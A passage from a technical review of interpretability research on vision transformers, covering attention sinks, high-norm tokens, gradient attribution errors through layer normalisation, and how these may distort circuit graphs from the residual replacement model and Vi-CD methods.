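| Qwen3-VL-4B | 24 / 5 | 0 / 41 | 73 / 73 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 34 / 5 | 0 / 72 | 71 / 68 |
| Pixtral-12B | 57 / 2 | 0 / 16 | 50 / 50 |

The attention maps change completely but the answers hardly change, because the sinks' value vectors contribute little to the attention output. In the layers where the sinks were strongest, they received 29 to 77 per cent of the image attention but contributed only 3 to 16 per cent of the length of the attention output.

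The edit did not increase attention to the object. The sinks' share went back to the text sink, and the object moved up the ranking because nothing outranked it any more. When Zhang and colleagues instead forced the freed attention onto the image, attention to the object rose by as much as 2.6 times, but accuracy still did not improve. Attention to a region is evidently a poor measure of how much the answer depends on that region.

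Gemma-4 is an exception. Most of its layers can attend only to nearby tokens, so question tokens often cannot attend to the text sink, and a few image tokens act as sinks instead. These image tokens have value vectors of ordinary size and supply much of the output. In the 12-billion-parameter version, the same edit changed the output considerably and did not clean up the attention map. Removing the sinks before plotting a map is therefore safe only after checking that the model's outputs stay the same.

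A cleaned map can still help locate relevant parts of an image. Zhang and colleagues gave each model an enlarged crop of the most-attended region whenever its predictions became uncertain. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the crop missed the object in 78 per cent of cases with the raw map and 10 per cent with the cleaned one. Across the 28 model-benchmark combinations tested with both maps, accuracy rose by an average of 2.9 points with the raw map and 4.1 with the cleaned one. These results show that the cleaned map often locates relevant evidence, but not that the model's first answer depended on that evidence.

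Sinks can also make maps unstable. Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Spike*, looked for massive activations on image tokens in 25 vision-language models, excluding tokens that already had extreme values when they entered the language model. Ten of the models formed such activations. In nine of those ten, about 97 per cent of the runs with a massive activation also had an attention sink, almost always on the same token.

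Common image corruptions, such as added noise, often created these activations or moved them to a different token. Ngnawé and colleagues could also create or remove them deliberately. In nine of the ten models, changing each colour value by at most 1/255 of its range, one step in an ordinary image file, was enough. The models' yes-or-no answers stayed the same in 93 to 100 per cent of attempts. Two pictures that look identical to a person and get the same answer can therefore produce attention maps with bright spots in different places.

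## Effects on circuit graphs

A circuit graph that combines SAE features with attribution scores can inherit errors from both. If an analyst labels a "dog" feature "clear sky" because it is most active on a sky token, the graph will show sky as a step towards "dog". A poor gradient estimate can then make that step look far more or less important than it is. Two recent methods build vision transformer circuits in very different ways, and high-norm tokens could affect each at several points.

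### Connecting features across layers

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* introduces the residual replacement model, which uses TopK SAEs trained on the residual stream of three Base-sized models: a ViT trained on labels, CLIP, and DINOv2 with registers. In its graph, every SAE feature is a node, and each layer has one more node for its SAE's reconstruction error. Edges run only between neighbouring layers. The graph has no nodes for attention heads or MLPs, so an edge covers all the computation between one recorded point and the next.

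The score of an edge from feature $u$ to feature $d$ in the next layer is

$$I(u \to d) = \nabla_d m \;\nabla_u d \;(u - u')$$

where $m$ is the logit of the target class minus the mean logit over all classes, and $u'$ is the median activation of $u$ over the dataset. Suppose a "green" feature has an activation of 5 and a median of 1. If each unit of it raises a "round fruit" feature by 0.5, and each unit of "round fruit" raises the score for "Granny Smith" by 0.2, the edge scores 0.2 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.4. This is attribution patching restricted to the part of the effect that passes through $d$.

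The search for a circuit starts at the output:

1. In the last layer, keep the *k* features with the largest estimated effect on the target class.
2. In the layer before, add up each feature's edge scores to the features already in the circuit, and keep the *k* highest.
3. Repeat until the first layer.

Earlier methods ranked a feature by its total effect on everything downstream. Ranking features by their edges to the existing circuit avoids selecting those that act mainly through nodes outside it. In a circuit with three features per layer for a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, features for green colour appear in layers 0 to 5, features for round shapes are added in layer 6, and a feature specific to Granny Smiths appears in layer 9.

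To measure faithfulness, the researchers set every feature outside the circuit to its median and computed how much of the class score remained, using 1,500 ImageNet photographs. The table gives the results as percentages.

| Features in the circuit | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 30.2 | 27.5 | 27.0 |
| Ranked by total effect, ordinary gradients | 64.9 | 58.9 | 50.7 |
| Ranked by edges, ordinary gradients | 74.2 | 64.1 | 52.2 |
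| Ranked by edges, corrected gradients | 94.1 | 85.1 | 82.3 |

Most of the improvement comes from correcting the gradients, which adds 20 to 30 points, while ranking by edges adds between 1.5 and 9.

Each faithfulness figure combines eleven circuit sizes, from no features to every feature in the model, so the 94.1 per cent is not the faithfulness of the three-feature circuits that the paper draws and labels. The evidence is weaker for individual links than for whole circuits. When the researchers ablated one layer's nodes and measured how far the activations of later nodes in the circuit fell, the best circuits beat random ones by 19 to 23 points, compared with 55 to 64 points for faithfulness.

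### Pruning edges between heads and MLPs

Żukowska and colleagues' method, Visual Circuit Discovery (Vi-CD), uses a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs, plus the input and the logits. To keep the graph manageable, they give all the heads in a layer one shared input node, so a model with 12 layers and 12 heads per layer has about 2,000 edges. Each edge carries one component's contribution to all the tokens at once, so the graph doesn't distinguish between token positions.

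The search compares each photograph with a copy in which an inpainting model has replaced the object with background:

1. Take 128 correctly classified photographs of one class, such as zebras, with their inpainted copies.
2. Run both versions through the model and store what each component adds to the residual stream.
3. Choose an edge and replace the contribution it carries with the one from the inpainted copy.
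4. If the zebra logit changes by less than a set threshold, leave the edge out of the circuit. Otherwise restore it.
5. Continue through the graph, keeping all earlier replacements in place.

The input to a component $v$ during this search is

$$\text{in}_v = \sum_{u}\big(i_{uv}\, r_u(x) + (1-i_{uv})\, r_u(\tilde{x})\big)$$

Here $r_u(x)$ is the contribution of component $u$ for the original photograph and $r_u(\tilde{x})$ its contribution for the inpainted copy. The indicator $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge is in the circuit and 0 if not.

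On a ViT-B trained on ImageNet labels, Vi-CD's circuits kept nearly perfect accuracy with fewer than 10 per cent of the edges. Circuits from the best gradient-based method needed about ten times as many edges for similar accuracy. OpenCLIP's Base model with 32-pixel patches showed the same pattern.

This accuracy was measured only on photographs of the target class, so a circuit that output "zebra" for every picture would also score 100 per cent. Żukowska and colleagues have some evidence that their circuits don't behave this way. When they merged the circuits for two classes, the merged circuit could distinguish the two classes without further training.

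Żukowska and colleagues also searched for each class's circuit 20 times with different photographs. The Jaccard similarity between two of these circuits (the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in either) was usually between 0.6 and 0.8. At a similarity of 0.6, two circuits of 200 edges each share 150 edges. Edges that start at attention heads were the least stable, and using more photographs made the circuits more alike. The researchers interpret the variation as real redundancy in the model, meaning that several overlapping circuits can do the same job.

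### How the two methods handle unusual tokens

According to its appendix, the residual replacement paper uses the version of DINOv2 with registers and trains its SAEs on [CLS], patch and register tokens together. Each token vector is first shifted and scaled to zero mean and unit variance, so high-norm tokens cannot dominate the SAE's loss through their length. This also makes it harder to meet the paper's 15 per cent limit on reconstruction error by fitting only the longest vectors. The paper does not discuss high-norm patches in the other two models or report separate results for registers.

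Żukowska and colleagues do not mention registers or high-norm tokens in their paper or its appendices. Their models are Base-sized, but Baxevanakis and colleagues found high-norm tokens in OpenCLIP at that size. The OpenCLIP model in the Vi-CD experiments comes from a different training run, so it needs a separate check for these tokens. It has only 49 patches per image, so even one high-norm token would be about 2 per cent of them.

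Some background features in the published circuits are probably unrelated to high-norm tokens. Three of the four CLIP circuits in the residual replacement paper's appendix, for a tennis ball, a wall clock and an oscilloscope, include features that the researchers label as background. These features are all in layers 0 to 2. If the norms in this CLIP model jump in the middle layers, as they do in OpenCLIP's Base model, the high-norm tokens have not yet formed by layer 2.

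Neither study measured how high-norm tokens affect its circuits, so the claim that averaging, gradients or baselines distort those circuits is an inference from how the methods work.

### Averaging hides where a feature is active

The residual replacement model averages each feature over all tokens, so a feature with an activation of 60 on six high-norm tokens and zero elsewhere looks the same as one with an activation of 10 on 36 object patches and zero elsewhere. In an image with 256 patches, both average 1.41.

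The edge score preserves more than this average does. The appendix derives it as a sum over the individual tokens:

$$I(u \to d) = \sum_i \nabla_{u_i}\Big[\sum_j (\nabla_{d_j} m)\, d_j\Big]\,(u_i - u_i')$$

where $u_i$ is the feature's activation on token *i*. Every token has its own gradient. If the class score is five times as sensitive to the feature on the dog as on the sky, the two features in the example get very different edge scores despite their equal averages. What the sum removes is the information about which tokens the score came from. Averaging is therefore more likely to cause a wrong label than a wrong choice of feature.

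Scaling the tokens also reduces the imbalance in the example but doesn't remove it. A vector of 768 coordinates with unit variance has a length of √768, or about 27.7. The SAE's dictionary directions have length 1, so a feature with an activation of 60 would be longer than the whole vector. But a high-norm token points mostly in one direction, so a single feature could still have an activation of nearly 27.7. On an ordinary token with 32 equally strong features at right angles, each would have an activation of about 27.7/√32, or 4.9. One feature on six high-norm tokens would then contribute as much to the average as one feature on 34 ordinary patches.

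A simple fix is to report separate totals for [CLS], registers, high-norm patches and all other patches. One backward pass gives the gradient for every upstream token, and the method sums over tokens only afterwards, so splitting the sum requires no extra passes. An analyst could then see, for example, that 80 per cent of an edge's score came from six patches of sky.

A different experiment in the same paper can test labels without token positions. It took seven classes known to have misleading associations, such as freight cars with graffiti, and ablated one suspicious feature for each. It then measured how well the model distinguished real members of the class from images that showed only the associated thing. The average area under the curve rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while overall accuracy fell only from 84.9 to 84.8 per cent. If the "graffiti" feature had carried information about the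 freight car itself, removing it should have made real freight cars harder to recognise, so the improvement supports these labels. This is a good way to test any feature that appears to represent background.

### Gradients fail on features that dominate a token

Layer normalisation causes a specific problem for attribution patching. Its effect on one large coordinate resembles the function

$$y = \frac{x}{\sqrt{x^2+1}}$$

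where $x$ is the large coordinate and the 1 represents everything else in the vector. At $x = 10$ the output is 0.995, and at $x = 0$ it is 0, so ablating the coordinate changes the output by 0.995. The slope at 10 is only about 0.001, so the gradient predicts a change of 0.01. Calculating the slope in the ablated run instead, at $x = 0$, gives a prediction of 10.

The gradient at 10 is so small because the vector points almost entirely along $x$, so increasing $x$ slightly hardly changes its direction. For this function, the ordinary gradient captures a fraction $1-s$ of the true effect, where $s$ is the share of the squared length that $x$ accounts for. A coordinate with a tenth of the squared length is credited with 90 per cent of its true effect, and one with 99 per cent is credited with about 1 per cent. The error is therefore largest for the direction that high-norm tokens share.

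Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, prove the general version. If an analyst multiplies the gradient through layer normalisation by the token vector itself, the result approaches zero, whatever the vector contains. They also describe two ways around the problem. Integrated gradients average the slope along the path from the baseline $x'$ to the actual value:

$$(x-x')\int_0^1 \frac{dy}{dx}\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

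For a function of one variable, this exactly equals the true change. In practice, a computer samples the slope at a limited number of points. LibraGrad, which the residual replacement model adapts, instead treats the denominator as a constant. At $x=10$ the slope then becomes 1/√101, and multiplying by 10 gives the right answer in one step.

| Estimate of the change when *x* falls from 10 to 0 | Value |
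|---|---|
| True change | 0.995 |
| Slope at 10 | 0.01 |
| Slope at 0 | 10 |
| Integrated gradients, 3 midpoints | 0.48 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 midpoints | 0.79 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 midpoints | 0.98 |
| Slope at 10 with the denominator held constant | 0.995 |

However, holding the denominator constant can hide the effect of an ablation. Suppose the 1 in the formula comes from a second coordinate that holds information about the dog. Normalisation reduces it to about 0.1 when the large coordinate is present, but leaves it at 1 when that coordinate is removed. Ablating the large coordinate therefore makes the dog information ten times stronger, a change of 0.90. The ordinary gradient predicts a change of 0.10 and LibraGrad predicts none. Mehri and colleagues treat the signal through the denominator as a flaw because they want to divide an output among the parts that contribute to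 it, but an analyst needs that signal to predict the effect of an ablation.

LibraGrad also holds the attention weights constant, so its scores don't include how a sink limits the attention on other tokens. It improves the residual replacement model more than any other correction, but it is also likely to obscure the attention-bias role of high-norm tokens. The faithfulness scores come from real ablations, so a large error would show up in them, but a graph can be faithful on average and still assign too little importance to the sinks.

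Tests on whole models confirm that ordinary gradients do badly, but they don't show that high-norm tokens are the reason. Żukowska and colleagues found that edges chosen by ordinary gradients produced circuits little better than random ones. Integrated gradients did better, but using 3, 5 or 10 steps made little difference. In the example, those step counts give 0.48, 0.79 and 0.98, so errors as extreme as the example's probably don't dominate in the models they tested. Such errors might also be rarer when comparing two images, because a feature need not fall all the way to zero.

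Integrated gradients do not always improve attribution. Mehri and colleagues removed image regions from a ViT-B's input in order of attributed importance and scored how quickly its predictions failed. Averaged over four datasets, random order scored 26.9, integrated gradients 36.6 and input times gradient 37.0. The best method with LibraGrad scored 62.8. LibraGrad raised most methods' scores in this test, but it lowered the score of input times gradient on a set of medical X-rays from 25.5 to 21.6.

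An analyst could measure how much of the error comes from high-norm tokens by comparing estimated and real ablation effects separately for these tokens and for ordinary patches. If layer normalisation is the main cause, the gap between estimated and real effects should widen as a feature's share of its token increases.

### Baselines that move the high-norm token

Żukowska and colleagues argue that inpainting protects their circuits from background artifacts. The background is the same in both pictures, so edges that carry only background information should show no difference between the two runs. But if a high-norm token on the sky holds information about the zebra, that token will also differ between the runs.

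Inpainting may also move the high-norm token. These tokens tend to form on plain patches, and the inpainted area may well be plain, so a token that was on the sky in the original image could appear in the middle of the inpainted one. An edge that helps create the high norm would then differ between the runs simply because it writes to a different token position.

Replacing some edges and not others can also produce states that neither picture would cause. Suppose the MLPs in layers 5 and 6 each supply half of the high norm. If the search keeps the edge from layer 5 and replaces the one from layer 6, the next component receives two tokens with moderately high norms instead of one with a very high norm. Later heads may respond to this combination, and the search would count their response as evidence about zebras.

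An edge's effect on the output may not be specific to zebras either. Suppose replacing edge A lowers the zebra logit by 2.1 on zebra photographs, the dog logit by 2.0 on dog photographs and the church logit by 2.2 on church photographs, while replacing edge B lowers the same logits by 1.5, 0.1 and 0.2. A search on zebras keeps both edges and ranks A higher, but only B's effect is mostly specific to zebras. Edge A might supply the attention sink that the model needs for every class.

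The residual replacement model subtracts the mean logit over all classes, which removes any change that shifts all of a photograph's logits equally. This subtraction would not expose edge A, because losing the edge makes each class harder to recognise in its own photographs. Finding edge A requires running the same replacement on photographs of other classes.

Vi-CD's circuits contain some class information. The circuits for two breeds of corgi share more edges with each other than with the circuit for a revolver, and the revolver circuit's closest match is the circuit for another weapon. The circuits for all classes could still share a core of edges unrelated to dogs or weapons. Those shared edges would be the first place to look for the components that create and use high-norm tokens.

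Median ablation has a related weakness. The appendix formula indexes the median by token, which suggests a separate median for each position, although the main text does not specify this. Because registers have fixed positions, such a median would preserve features that are active in them in every image. High-norm patches, however, appear at different positions in different images. If fewer than half of the images have one at a given position, the median activation of its characteristic feature there is zero, and ablation removes the feature. The same procedure could then preserve the attention sink in DINOv2 with registers but destroy it in CLIP. Taking a separate median over high-norm tokens would avoid this.

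### Comparing circuits in one model

No published study appears to compare one model's circuits with and without a test-time register. Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens in Vision Transformers*, acknowledge that their interventions do not identify the circuit that routes information into these tokens or show when it emerges during training.

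Such an experiment could be run with existing methods and tools. Jiang and colleagues' test-time register leaves the weights unchanged, so every edge between heads and MLPs in the edited model corresponds exactly to one in the original. Joseph and colleagues' toolkit supports interventions and automatic circuit searches on vision transformers. OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 would be a sensible choice of model, because Jiang and colleagues have found its register neurons and shown that the edit preserves its accuracy.

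The experiment would search for circuits under four conditions:

| Condition | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Unedited model | how much circuits vary between searches |
| Blank token added, no activations moved | the effect of an extra token alone |
| Test-time register | the effect of moving the high norms off the patches |
| Blank token added, with activations moved from an equal number of random neurons in the same layers | the effect of moving activations in general |

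Running 20 searches for each of ten classes in every condition would take 800 searches. Vi-CD has to test every edge at least once per search, so a pilot with two or three classes would be a reasonable start.

The comparison has to account for ordinary variation between searches, so each pair of circuits comes from different samples of photographs. Let $J_{\text{within}}$ be the average Jaccard similarity between two circuits from the unedited model, and let $J_{\text{between}}$ be the average similarity between a circuit from the unedited model and one from the model with a test-time register. If the values are 0.70 and 0.69, moving the high norms made almost no difference to the edges. If they are 0.70 and 0.45, while both blank-token conditions stay near 0.70, the high-norm patches had a large effect on the circuit. The register might also make circuits from different searches more similar,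 because the high norm would no longer move when inpainting changes the picture. This greater similarity would be evidence for the baseline problem.

A small difference would need careful interpretation because Vi-CD's edges cover all tokens at once, so a circuit could look identical even after the high norm had moved from the sky to the register. The experiment should therefore also split each edge into its contributions to [CLS], ordinary patches, and high-norm patches or the register. If an edge's share on the sky fell to zero and its share on the register rose by the same amount, that would show that the model routes the same computation through a different token.

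Training one SAE on activations from the model both with and without test-time registers would give the two feature graphs the same set of possible nodes. An SAE trained only on the unedited model has no test-time registers in its training data, and two separately trained SAEs may learn different features.

Three further controls would help to explain any difference.

As a control, the analyst can replace the high-norm patches in the unedited model and, in a separate run, the same number of randomly chosen ordinary patches from equally plain background. If both replacements change the circuit by the same amount, the high norm does not explain the change. Swapping in high-norm tokens from other images, as Parodi and colleagues did with registers, would then separate the effect of the tokens' content from the effect of their role as a sink.

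**Joint ablation.** An image may have several high-norm tokens that can substitute for one another, as Varma and colleagues propose for registers. A search that tests these tokens one at a time could discard the first as unnecessary, then keep the next as essential only because the first is gone. The token left in the circuit would then depend on the search order. The analyst should therefore ablate the tokens singly, in pairs and all together, and repeat the search in several orders.

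Researchers should also run each replacement on photographs of other classes and record the change in the correct class's logit each time. The drop on zebras minus the average drop on the other classes measures how specific the edge is to zebras. In the earlier example, this measure is 0 for edge A, whose drop on zebras was 2.1, and 1.35 for edge B.

Żukowska and colleagues' steering work shows why random controls are worth running. In one test, they suppressed weapon-related directions along the edges of a weapon circuit to stop OpenCLIP from matching harmless pictures with captions that contained danger words. This reduced the rate of false matches from 11.7 per cent to about 5 per cent. Doing the same along an equal number of random edges reduced it to about 9 per cent, so roughly 40 per cent of the improvement did not depend on finding the right circuit.

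### Keeping the tokens or removing them

The strongest reason to keep high-norm tokens in a circuit graph is that the model uses them. Zeroing the register neurons lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy by 15.7 points, and in the larger DINOv2 models the patches alone do not reproduce what the last attention layer adds to [CLS]. A graph that omits these tokens may be unfaithful, or may stay faithful only because other components compensate in the altered model. It would also hide any case where information about the object travels through the background.

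One reason to remove high-norm tokens and registers from a circuit graph is that much of what they do seems to be the same for every image. A node that does the same thing for zebras and horses does little to explain how the model tells them apart. Circuit descriptions rarely include layer normalisation for a similar reason, since every component needs it. High-norm patches also change position between images, which makes it hard to average circuits over a class.

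Adding a test-time register is a better way to simplify the graph than deleting the high-norm tokens, because the register keeps the attention sink and occupies the same position in the original and inpainted images. The resulting circuit still describes an edited model, so any claim about the original model needs to be checked on that model.

When analysing the original model, it is better by default to keep high-norm tokens as separate nodes and label them by type rather than by the image patch at their position. Swapping in a token from another image can then make the label more specific. If the replacement works just as well, the token can fairly be labelled "attention sink, independent of the image" for that behaviour. If the model's answer changes, the token carries information about the original image, and the next step is to trace where that information came from.
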